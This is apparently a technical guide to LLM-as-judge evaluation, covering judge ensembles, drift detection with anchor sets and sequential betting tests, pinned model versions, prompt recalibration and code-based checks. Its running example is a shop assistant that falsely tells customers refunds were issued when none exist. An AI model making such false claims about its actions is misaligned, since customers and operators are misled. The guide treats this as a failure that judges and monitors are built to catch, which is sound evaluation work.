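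Other tests also found little or no gain from combining judges. A vote among Sun and colleagues' three best judges was about one point more accurate than the best one alone, at several times the cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle verdict of three judges never beat the most accurate single judge. Asking the same model repeatedly also helped little in Yang, Hou and Yang's *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), where taking five votes from a small model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

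These comparisons slightly understate how useful the groups are, because a team doesn't know which judge is best until it has labelled data. Averaging ratings also seems to work better than voting on pass or fail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models brought average ratings of sentiment and toxicity 35–37% closer to people's, probably because some models rate too high and others too low.

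A veto rule targets leniency more directly. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment if at least four of their 14 judges rejected it. This raised the catch rate from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, and the good-pass rate was still 95.5%. The largest error in any model's estimated pass rate fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. But they chose the threshold of four using the human labels, and the rule let through more than two-thirds of the invalid comments.

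Fixing the harness can produce some of the improvement people might credit to voting. About 10% of the verdicts in that study were missing or didn't match a comment. Repairing most of them cut the largest error under majority voting from 14.8 points to 4.8.

Jain and colleagues got the smallest errors by estimating every judge's *s* and *c* together with every model's pass rate. Using human labels for five models, they predicted the pass rate of the sixth to within 1.2 points. Without human labels, their largest error was 15.8 points. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology test. The 1.2-point error is also less impressive because five of the six true pass rates were between 92.8% and 95.4%, so guessing 93% for each of those five would have been off by at most 2.4 points.

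The evidence for asking the judge narrower questions is mostly indirect. Madvil and colleagues' step-by-step judging reduced false alarms, but that result doesn't cover missed errors. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the judge to verify that the agent finished the task, but they haven't tested this. The evidence for paying for a stronger judge is clearer. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge in their test, at about ten cents per run.

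A team can find out which option works best on its own failures by running each one on the same labelled examples and comparing the catch rates. The lamp shop could start by reading the 18 false passes. If most involve a promise that never uses the word "refund", it could add an example of that wording to the prompt and test the new version on newly labelled examples.

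## Detecting when a judge's verdicts have shifted

The shop's corrected pass rates are right only while the judge keeps the good-pass and catch rates that the engineer measured. Judge drift is a change over time in how well a judge agrees with reference labels, and it has two causes. The judge can change, because its provider updates the model or an engineer edits its prompt. The conversations can also change, and the same judge is worse at grading the new ones.

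### Why a falling score is ambiguous

Suppose the judge used to pass 89.5% of refund conversations and now passes 84%. The formula for the reported pass rate allows more than one explanation:

| Situation | Good replies | Good-pass rate | Catch rate | Pass rate the shop sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 95% | 60% | 89.5% |
| The assistant gets worse | 80% | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| The judge gets stricter | 90% | 90% | 70% | 84% |
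| The assistant gets worse and the judge more lenient | 80% | 98% | 45% | 89.4% |

Either a worse assistant or a stricter judge can lower the score to 84%, so the engineer can't tell from the score whether to roll back the assistant. If the assistant gets worse while the judge becomes more lenient, the score barely moves and nobody investigates.

### Regrading a fixed set of outputs

Li uses an anchor set to tell whether the judge or the assistant has changed. The set is a fixed collection of outputs and their human labels, which the team sets aside before monitoring begins. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth new conversation, the current judge regrades one output picked at random from the set. Changes to the assistant can't affect these old outputs, so if the judge's average score on them moves by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

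For each regraded anchor, the monitor calculates the gap between the judge's score and the human label, and compares it with the average gap at the start. A judge that was always slightly lenient therefore sets off an alarm only if its leniency changes. Human labels show whether a change was an improvement, while the old judge's verdicts on the same outputs would show only that something had changed.

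Li then uses imaginary bets to decide when the difference is too large to be chance. In a simplified version for the lamp shop, the judge originally passed 60% of the anchors. The monitor starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. The money grows by 30% whenever the judge fails an anchor and shrinks by 20% whenever it passes one. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair, because 0.4 × 1.30 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 1. If the judge now passes only 40% of anchors, the money grows by 10% per bet on average and typically reaches $20 after about 44 regrades.

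The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the money by 20, however long the betting continues. The shop can therefore check the total after every regrade and raise an alarm at $20. It also needs a second pot to bet that the judge has become more lenient, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%. Li's monitor adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier results and keeps separate pots for each quality the judge scores.

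### Deciding between "none", "system" and "judge"

A second monitor watches the judge's scores on new outputs and raises an alarm if they fall. Li combines the two alarms into one verdict:

- "None" if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- "Judge" if the anchors raise an alarm before the other monitor does, or within a set waiting period afterwards.
- "System" if scores on new outputs raise an alarm and the anchors stay quiet throughout the waiting period.

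The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which may set off that alarm first. If the product and the judge both change, the verdict is "judge", because the evidence against the product comes from a judge the team can't currently trust. After repairing the judge, the team has to recheck the product.

Li tested the method on two collections of outputs that people had already rated, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each simulated run contained 1,200 outputs, and any change began after the first 300. The monitor used 200 anchors, regraded one after every five outputs, and waited for 300 outputs before attributing a change to the product.

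| What changed | Correct verdict | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model replaced the judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge got a stricter prompt (in half the runs, the product also got worse) | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| The product got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Li calls the change a silent version update, but it replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model. The new judge was also more lenient, and the second monitor only responds to falling scores, so it was unlikely to wrongly signal a problem with the product. The result still shows that anchors can detect a small shift, since average scores rose by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale.

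The stricter prompt is a better test of whether the method can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. It instructed the same model to choose the lower score when undecided between two, which lowered the scores of both new outputs and anchors. In the ten failures, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product. It made this error 29 times when the waiting period was only 50 outputs.

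The number of anchors also matters. With 50 anchors and one regrade every 20 outputs, the method detected the replacement judge in only 4 of 60 runs. In another test, with a larger artificial shift and a short waiting period, the method using this sparse schedule wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

The method costs little to run but can be slow. With 200 refund conversations a day, the lamp shop would regrade 40 anchors daily, for about six cents at the price Li paid. In the chatbot test, the typical run needed 498 more outputs to detect the replacement judge, or about two and a half days of the shop's conversations.

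### Why constant testing raises false alarms

Li compared the betting method with a more familiar one, a z-test on the most recent anchor grades, repeated after every regrade. A z-test checks whether an average differs from its baseline by more than chance would usually explain. At the common 5% setting, a single test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Repeating the test throughout a run raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged chatbot runs and 67% of the unchanged summary runs, compared with 3% of each for the betting method.

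An unchanged judge's recent average moves up and down by chance, partly because some anchors are harder than others. A single test at a time chosen in advance is unlikely to fall in an unusual stretch, but testing after every regrade means any unusual stretch could cause a false alarm. If the tests were independent, 14 of them would give a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. The risk grows more slowly in practice because consecutive tests share most of their data, but a 1,200-output run can include more than 200 tests.

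A small team could avoid the betting method by regrading the whole anchor set once a week, which would cost about 31 cents for 200 short replies. Weekly tests at a 5% threshold would still produce two or three false alarms a year. A 0.1% threshold would reduce that to about one every 20 years, but the team would miss more small changes.

### Changes that an average hides

Li's anchors detect changes in the judge's average score, but a judge can change many individual scores without moving its average much. In Li's data, the replacement judge changed the average correctness score by only 0.008 but gave a different score to 30% of the chatbot answers.

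Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three judge models on machine-learning research proposals whose flaws reviewers had already identified. They describe three kinds of change, each of which needs a different response:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores move up or down together | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Adjust the scores |
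| Outputs change places in the ranking | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Regrade old outputs with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| The judge stops distinguishing between outputs | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

Gemma's two shifts largely cancelled out, so the average change could easily have been chance. A monitor that tracked only the average might have missed them. The new version was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so a change in a judge can be an improvement. The lamp shop's judge could similarly start rejecting more false refund claims and accepting more truthful replies while its overall pass rate stayed the same. The shop should therefore calculate the good-pass rate and the catch rate separately on its anchors, which need to include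 plenty of both good and bad replies.

Someone reading only the judge's explanations could easily miss the Mistral failure. The new version still wrote specific reasons for each proposal and could still list flaws, but it gave nearly every proposal the same score. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem, and the same version graded code reviews without it. Teams therefore need to test a new judge on their own material, with their own prompt.

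Newer judges also weren't always stricter in these results, contrary to a common assumption. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. Yang and colleagues found no clear improvement in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases.

Zhang and Yang suggest auditing a new judge with about 200 calls before switching to it. The audit first checks whether more than half the scores are identical or the judge barely separates good outputs from bad ones. It then checks whether the ranking has changed more than it does when one version of the judge grades everything twice. Finally, it checks whether more than 10% of outputs have switched between passing and failing. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so they are a starting point for other teams.

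Anchors can also understate how much a change will matter. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions disagreed about the pass mark on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of a larger set of proposals. Adjusting the new scores to match the old ones reduced the 33% to 19%. It makes sense to run both versions on recent live outputs as well as on the anchors.

### Pinned versions and what happens when they end

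The simplest protection against a silent change is to pin the judge by requesting a dated version of the model, because the provider can change the model behind a general name. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. The update was meant to improve the model's writing style, but any judge that used the model under that name could have started grading differently.

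Pinning a judge doesn't make every verdict repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran pinned judges ten times on the same material, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers, two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. Across judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These reversals mostly averaged out, and every model that beat the benchmark's reference answers in one run did so in every run.

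Verdicts are less stable when the models are evenly matched. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two such models, an identical rerun changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Rerunning moved the overall result by 0.5 to 1.2 points, while changing the judge moved it by up to four. The engineer should therefore run the old version twice and count how many verdicts change before blaming a new version for a few reversals.

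Providers also withdraw pinned versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests fail. OpenAI stops accepting requests through its standard API after a model's shutdown date. According to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would remove six dated versions on 11 December, including the GPT-5 version from August 2025. A team that pinned its judge to that version at release could have used it for 16 months.

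When a provider withdraws a model, it can end a comparison that depends on it. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models causes this problem for researchers and has committed to preserving the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) long term, but that doesn't give the lamp shop access to its old judge. A team that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware can keep using it, but has to maintain the hardware.

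During the notice period, the shop should run both judges on its anchors and on several weeks of recent conversations. It can then work out how much of any change in its scores comes from the new judge, which it can't do once the old one is gone. It also has to measure the new judge's good-pass and catch rates before using them to correct any pass rates.

The harness should stop with an error if the old judge becomes unavailable, because switching to another model automatically would hide the change. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested debates between judges. Their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict and didn't log when that happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement after a debate was real.

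### Edited prompts

An engineer can also change the judge by editing its prompt. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a judge's criteria can preserve its agreement with human labels on a benchmark while making its verdicts less accurate on other material. They also found that ordinary attempts to improve the criteria often had this effect.

For example, the lamp shop's engineer might tell the judge not to fail general statements about how long refunds take. The judge could still give the right verdict on every anchor about a lamp. But it might now pass a reply that tells a subscriber "credits take five days to appear" when nobody has issued the credit.

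Before adopting an edit, the engineer can run the old and new prompts on several hundred recent conversations and read the cases where the verdicts differ. She doesn't need to label the rest, because their verdicts didn't change. Some verdicts will differ only because of run-to-run variation, so she should rerun the cases that differ before drawing conclusions.

### New material for an unchanged judge

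When the lamp shop starts selling subscriptions, the assistant starts telling customers things like "I've taken this month off your next bill". The judge checks for claims about refunds, so it may pass this reply even when nobody has changed the bill. Its verdicts on the anchors will be as accurate as before, because the anchors all involve product refunds.

Li's method would give the wrong answer here. If the judge wrongly passes the new replies, neither monitor raises an alarm and the verdict is "none". If it wrongly fails enough of them, scores fall while the anchors stay steady, and the verdict is "system". The method assumes that an unchanged judge is a reliable one, so it needs fresh human labels alongside the anchors:

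| Judge's agreement with anchor labels | Judge's agreement with fresh labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The judge is still reliable, so a falling score probably reflects the product |
| Falls | Falls | The judge has changed |
| Steady | Falls | The material has changed, or the person labelling it has changed her standards |
| Falls | Steady | The judge has changed in a way that doesn't affect current conversations, or the anchors are out of date |

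If the support lead has changed her standards (criteria drift), she should relabel the anchors before anyone adjusts the judge. A small sample of fresh labels can easily miss a new problem, so a launch such as subscriptions is a good reason to label an extra batch of the new conversations without waiting for the score to change.

### When recalibration helps and when it doesn't

When fresh labels show that an unchanged judge has become less accurate, the team can use those labels to revise the judge's prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested repeated revisions on streams of 500 turns from German and English online-shop conversations. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and an open-weight Gemma 4 model, scored each turn from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far the scores were from human ratings.

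The study tested five ways of revising the judge's prompt, alone and in combination. GEPA tunes the prompt, SIMBA adds rules and examples, Rubric Synthesis rewrites only the scoring criteria, and the other two search for the most useful set of examples. The software revised the prompt at set points, including turns 163, 265 and 417. The mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

The table shows how much lower the judge's error was with the revised prompt than with the original. A negative figure means the revised prompt did worse. "Low-First" and "Split" are two of the three types of stream.

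| Stream, judge and method | Just before the change | Just after it | After the revision at turn 265 | After the revision at turn 417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-First, GPT, Rubric Synthesis | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| Low-First, GPT, GEPA plus examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Low-First, Gemma, SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Split, GPT, Rubric Synthesis | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |

By the end, all 12 combinations of judge and method tested on these streams were typically better than the original prompt, though most hadn't regained their earlier advantage. No single method was best for both judges.

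The first revision after the change sometimes made things worse. In the Split stream, four of the six GPT combinations were already doing worse than the original prompt, and all four fell further behind after turn 265, so for a while the shop would have done better by undoing all its revisions. With Rubric Synthesis, the average error reached 1.33 points on the five-point scale, about twice the original prompt's.

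The choice of examples may explain part of this. At turn 265, the software learned from turns 164 to 265 but tested the candidate prompts on turns 96 to 163, all from before the change, so it was likely to select prompts that suited the old material. By turn 417, half of the test examples came from after the change. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the prompts had become too specialised, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

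Revising the prompt as soon as errors rose worked better than following a fixed schedule in most of the settings they tried. The most responsive version revised the prompt whenever the average error over the latest 20 turns reached 0.4 points. It reduced overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 with Rubric Synthesis and from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA. But 0.4 was below the judge's usual error, so the software probably revised the prompt almost as often as it could, up to 25 times instead of six.

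The lamp shop shouldn't expect the same gains. The original prompt was easy to improve because it told the judge to compare several inputs when it saw only one response. Each combination was also run only three times per type of stream. Most importantly, the software immediately received a human rating for every turn. The support lead would need more than three hours a day to label all 200 refund conversations, so she would have to work from a sample and would notice changes later. When revising the prompt, she should set aside some of the labels from after the change and use them to compare the new prompt with both the current one and the original.

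## Replacing a judge with code

Each time the judge or the conversations change, somebody has to label new examples, retest the judge and perhaps revise its prompt. A code check doesn't need this recalibration, but it can only apply the rule its programmer wrote, so the shop has to work out how much of the judge's job a written rule can do.

### When a rule can read the failure

Code can replace a judge if a program can look up evidence of the failure and that evidence settles the verdict without interpretation. hamel.dev contrasts two failures of an assistant for estate agents. When the assistant suggests an unavailable viewing, a program can catch the mistake by checking the list of available times. When it confuses one type of client with another, the mistake shows only in what it writes and how, so the test needs a judge.

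Code can only partly check for the refund failure. It can read the refunds table, but it can match the reply's wording only against phrases somebody has already thought of.

The reasons the support lead stores with her labels show which kind of failure she has. If most of them refer to a field and a value, such as "no processed row", an engineer can turn them into a condition. If they are more like "she'll think the money is coming", the verdict depends on what a customer would understand.

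It also helps to wait until the rule stops changing before coding it. The shop adopted three versions of its refund rule in three weeks, so an engineer who coded the first would have had to rewrite and retest the check twice.

### Forms of code check

| Form | What the code reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The structure of an output | The refund request is valid JSON and contains an order number and an amount |
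| Exact value or pattern | A number, word or phrase in the output | The price in the reply equals the price stored for the order |
| Tool call | The names, details and order of calls in the trace | The assistant verified the customer's identity before it called the refund tool |
| Database state | The records after the run | Order 4417 has exactly one processed refund of $48 |
| Static analysis | Program code that the assistant wrote, without running it | A script contains no type errors or known security faults |

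Static analysis is no use for checking the lamp shop's assistant, which doesn't write programs, but Anthropic includes it in a sample task where a coding agent must fix a login that accepts empty passwords. Three standard tools scan the agent's code, and separate tests run the repaired login to check whether it rejects an empty password. Static analysis could find a careless repair, but only running the login shows whether the repair works.

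Tool-call checks are easy to make too strict. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect, and prefers to grade the result. The identity check is a reasonable exception because the shop's policy requires verifying a customer before paying her, and the final records may look the same even if the agent verifies her afterward.

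Checking the database is usually the strongest way to verify that an agent completed an action. For example, WebArena, a public benchmark for agents that use websites, looks for an order in the site's records rather than relying on the confirmation page.

### Failures that should skip the judge

If one of these forms captures the whole failure, a judge adds nothing. In hamel.dev's example, a test prompts a contact-management assistant to add a contact, then queries the database for exactly one record with the requested details. The engineer only needs examples that should pass and examples that should fail for each condition in the check, plus any important edge cases. For a simple rule, that may be a handful.

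Once a reviewer has noted malformed output, wrong tool details, incorrect totals or missing records, code can check for them directly. Code can also check word limits, which participants in the EvalGen study by Shankar and colleagues found hard to grade by eye. EvalGen let them choose between code and an LLM judge for each criterion, and they usually kept the tool's suggestion, even in the rare cases when it proposed asking an LLM to count words.

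Before choosing a grader for each note, the engineer can check where the evidence is. A duplicate refund, for example, is fully visible in the table, so the engineer should never use a judge to check for one.

### The refund check and what it leaves out

The query on the refunds table already covers staged tests. For live conversations, the engineer also has to test what the reply claims. After reading the labelled replies, she might write this:

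```python
import re

DONE = re.compile(r"\b(I|we)('ve| have)( just)? refunded\b", re.I)
COMING = re.compile(r"(refund|money|\$[\d.]+) is on its way\b", re.I)

def passes(reply, refund_rows):
    statuses = {row["status"] for row in refund_rows}
    if DONE.search(reply) and "processed" not in statuses:
        return False
    if COMING.search(reply) and not statuses & {"pending", "processed"}:
        return False
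    return True
```

The two patterns look for the most common claims, and the conditions follow version 3 of the shop's rule. The check gives the same result as the rule on the first two replies below but not on the others.

| Reply | Refund records | Verdict under the rule | Verdict of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded $48 to your card." | None | Fail | Fail |
| "Your $48 is on its way." | $48.00, pending | Pass | Pass |
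| "I've refunded $48 to your card." | $4.80, processed | Fail | Pass |
| "Yes, that's done." (The customer had asked about her refund.) | None | Fail | Pass |
| "You'll see the $48 within five days." | None | Fail | Pass |

The third row is an oversight that the engineer can fix by comparing amounts. The fourth is harder to fix because the claim is in the customer's question and the reply only confirms it.

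The last reply misleadingly promises a future refund, and it shows the limit of the method. A pattern for "you'll see the $48" would catch it, but would also reject "You'll see the $48 within five days of our receiving the lamp", which is true if the shop is waiting for a return. The engineer could write an exception for that sentence, but replies to other customers will state different conditions in different words. Code checks also miss other bad replies and reject other good ones, but this problem would remain even if the code had no bugs.

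In exchange, the shop gets a check that runs in a fraction of a millisecond. hamel.dev distinguishes evaluators, which grade a reply after the customer has seen it, from guardrails, which run before the system sends it. LLM judges are usually too slow and too variable to be guardrails. As a guardrail, the code check could hold back "I've refunded $48" while the table is empty and have the assistant try again. Each false fail would block a truthful reply, so a guardrail should contain only the patterns that are almost never wrong.

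### Handing over from the judge

Before the shop relies on the code, it should run the judge and the code side by side on labelled replies that neither has influenced. Suppose the support lead labels 50 bad replies and 50 good ones, and the two graders give these verdicts:

| | Bad replies | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 20 | 0 |
| Only the judge rejects | 10 | 2 |
| Only the code rejects | 8 | 3 |
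| Both accept | 12 | 45 |

The judge catches 30 of the 50 bad replies and the code catches 28, but not all the same ones. If the shop replaced the judge with the code, it would gain eight catches and lose ten. If it rejected a reply whenever either grader did, it would catch 38 of the 50 bad replies but also wrongly reject five of the 50 good ones.

The engineer then reads the 23 replies on which the graders disagree. Some will contain wording that she can safely add to the code, and others will show a mistake by the judge. In a few, the label may be wrong or the rule may not cover the case, and the support lead decides those. The rest are failures that only a reader can recognise, and the engineer should list them so that the team knows what the code doesn't test. She should also read the 12 bad replies that both graders accepted.

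If she changes the code after this, she needs fresh labelled replies to measure it again, just as she would for a revised judge.

Next, the shop can run both graders on live conversations for a week or two while its reports still use the judge's verdicts. These conversations may include wordings and refund statuses that the labelled set lacks. Reading the ones where the graders disagree is also an easy way to find bad replies that the labelled set doesn't cover.

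After the switch, the code grades every conversation and the judge grades a random sample of those that the code accepts. hamel.dev suggests a similar division, with cheap checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample. The sample has to be large enough for the judge to find errors that the code misses, since the judge misses many of them too. In the labelled set, it caught only ten of the 22 bad replies that the code accepted, or 45%. At that rate, if 1% of the accepted conversations contain a false claim and the judge grades 40 a day, it has about a 72% chance of catching at least one in a week. When it does, somebody should check whether the reply is an isolated case or contains a new wording that the assistant now uses regularly.

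The lamp shop may not want to go that far. Judging all 200 of its daily refund conversations costs about 31 cents at the price Li paid, and the judge catches failures that the code doesn't. Adding the code and still judging every conversation makes more sense for the shop. A company with two million such conversations a day would pay about $3,100 daily for the judge, so it has a much better reason to judge only a sample.

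### Checks derived from prompt edits

So far the engineer has written every check by hand. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this in *SPADE*. They noticed that developers often respond to a bad output by adding a sentence to the system's prompt, so the prompt's history records past failures.

SPADE's example is a system that writes notes recommending films. Its developer first asks for a concise note, then replaces this with a 100-word limit, and later forbids any mention of the user's race. SPADE gives every edit to GPT-4, which describes the criteria the edit implies and then writes a Python function to check each criterion. A function can count words, search for a phrase or ask an LLM a yes-or-no question, so the results are a mixture of code checks and small judges.

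This produces far too many checks. One system that suggests outfits had 16 versions of its prompt and 106 candidate checks. They can't all be used, because some reject every output. Dropping each check that wrongly rejected more than 25% of good outputs left 67 checks, which together still rejected 88% of the good outputs.

An output has to pass every check, so false rejections accumulate. If *k* independent checks each wrongly reject a share *f* of good outputs, together they reject 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ of them. With 67 checks, an error rate of 3% each means rejecting 87% of good outputs. A team that adds a small test after every incident can end up rejecting most good outputs, even if each test was reasonable to add.

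SPADE therefore chooses the set as a whole. It looks for the smallest group of checks that together

- catch at least 60% of the bad outputs, and
- wrongly reject at most 25% of the good ones.

Each candidate becomes a variable that is 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and the two requirements become inequalities. Choosing which candidates to keep is then an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which ordinary software solved in about a second or less. For the outfit system, three checks were enough.

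Such a small set has an obvious weakness. The researchers had about 75 labelled outputs per system, and if none of them exceeds a word limit, the solver sees no reason to keep the check for that limit. A second version of SPADE therefore also penalises dropping a check, unless GPT-4 finds that one of the remaining checks would catch the same failures. Across nine systems, the three approaches compare as follows:

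| How the checks are chosen | Checks kept | Average catch rate | Average false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check with an acceptable error rate of its own | 235 | Nearly 100% | 32% |
| The smallest set | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| The smallest set, with a penalty for lost coverage | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The last row looks best, but someone would still have to maintain an average of 19 checks per system. The rates are also optimistic, because they come from the same labelled outputs that the solver used to choose the checks.

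Another problem appeared when people ran a public version of the tool more than 2,000 times. Many runs used prompts that told a chat assistant to avoid unrelated topics. GPT-4 wrote code to search the reply for phrases such as "unrelated" and "I'm sorry, I did not find anything related", when it should have written a question for a judge. Today's models would probably avoid this mistake, but it is still a good reason to read generated checks before using them.

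### Four chosen checks against nine automatic ones

Several of the same researchers later asked whether a person's involvement improves the result. The EvalGen paper, by Shankar and colleagues, compares SPADE, which works from the prompt alone, with EvalGen, which lets a person edit the criteria before it writes any checks. The comparison used two systems built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and the other extracted facts from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details.

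| System and tool | Checks | Catch rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |
| Medical facts, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical facts, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |

On product descriptions, EvalGen's smaller set of checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's caught 49%. The gap is proportionally larger when measured against chance. A grader that rejected 39% of outputs at random would catch 39% of the bad ones, and EvalGen's set beat that by 34 points, compared with only ten for SPADE's.

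Neither set would be good enough for a release test. The four checks still rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The researchers had wanted a false-fail rate of at most 10%, but SPADE couldn't find a workable set until they raised the limit to 40%. On the medical task, both tools missed two-thirds of the failures.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of human input somewhat. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so they knew what earned a good grade better than a typical user would. On the other hand, EvalGen selected its checks using only 16 graded outputs, while SPADE used all of them. The two tools also select checks differently, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the criteria.

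The product descriptions were supposed to leave out anything negative from customers' reviews. SPADE checked this with a list of banned phrases, including "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen used an LLM judge that checked whether the description was entirely positive. The researchers called the phrase list unrealistic and the judge more pragmatic, though they didn't report a separate score for either. Their preference makes sense, because the list would reject "you won't be disappointed" and accept "the zip broke within a week".

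So a team can also replace code with a judge. A team that begins with a list of phrases and has to add exceptions every week should consider writing a question for a judge instead. The shop's engineer would face that decision if she kept extending her patterns to cover promises.

### Committees of programs

Other researchers have tried to replace whole judges, including judges of general quality. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes PAJAMA, which chooses the better of two answers to a question. PAJAMA asks a model once to write a program with the logic it would use to judge answers, then runs the program on any number of answers without calling the model again.

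Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs, each judging answers on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, readability or logical order. Each program scores the two answers in a pair separately and votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are too close. The researchers used up to 500 labelled pairs per dataset to select the most accurate programs, keeping between 8 and 21, and combined their votes with a statistical method that gives more weight to the more reliable programs.

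The committees chose the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average, but their accuracy varied widely between datasets. They judged 439 pairs a second on an ordinary processor, about 47 times as many as OLMo-2-13B, a model of similar accuracy, did on a graphics card. GPT-4 had supplied the "correct" answers for 57% of the pairs, and people had supplied or contributed to the rest.

| Judge | All pairs | Pairs labelled by GPT-4 | Pairs labelled wholly or partly by people |
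|---|---|---|---|
| Committees of programs | 78.1% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.7% | 90.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 85.7% | 95.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (the most accurate) | 87.8% | 98.3% | 73.9% |

On preference labels that people helped decide, the programs were about five points behind the most accurate judge, compared with 13 points on GPT-4's labels. The smaller gap makes the programs look better, but such preferences are also noisy. Even the strongest judges matched them only about three-quarters of the time, when guessing would score 50%, and the researchers had already removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed.

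PAJAMA can also send doubtful pairs to a model, for example when the programs' votes are split. With small models, this was often more accurate than using either the programs or the model alone. OLMo-3-7B alone was right 81.6% of the time, and together with the programs it reached 82.2% at about twice the speed. For most small models, accuracy was highest when 32% to 42% of pairs were sent to the model. The lamp shop could do the same by letting code settle the clear refund claims and sending only the rest to its judge.

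Another advantage is that each program scores one answer at a time, so swapping the order of the answers never changes the result, whereas it changed 40% to 94% of the verdicts of the nine small models in the test. People can also read and repair a program, though seeing a bias in the code doesn't guarantee that an edit will remove it. The programs favoured answers with elaborate formatting. After a coding agent removed their bonuses for bullets and numbered lists, the share of verdicts that changed when one answer gained extra formatting fell from 23% to 14%, but the formatted answer won 53% of the time, up from 49%.

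### One program for each search topic

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a narrower task. People who test search engines need to know how relevant each document is to a query, and they increasingly use LLMs to judge this. The paper's method, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs for each query. Each program grades every document from 0 to 3, and the system averages the three grades and rounds down.

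Each program runs a few yes-or-no checks on a passage, such as whether it is on topic and whether it contains an exact answer, and a fixed formula turns the results into a grade. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for sentences that mention the founding together with 1865 or 1878. The model that wrote the program supplied these likely answers itself.

The researchers compared the programs with trained assessors from the US standards agency NIST. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows results for four of their seven collections, with an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for comparison.

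| Collection | Programs, no labels | Sonnet, no labels | Programs, 16 labels per query | Sonnet, 16 labels per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| News articles | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Covid research papers | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

On short passages, the programs did as well as Sonnet when they had no labels and better when they had some. They did worse on longer documents, where the queries came with detailed conditions for relevance. The gain from labels depended on choosing examples from every grade, which the researchers could do only because they already knew the grades. Labelling the top three results of a keyword search barely helped.

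Writing the programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per query with up to 16 labels, and running them cost almost nothing. Because writing them is a fixed cost, ExecJudges was cheaper than Sonnet only for queries with more than about 200 to 350 documents.

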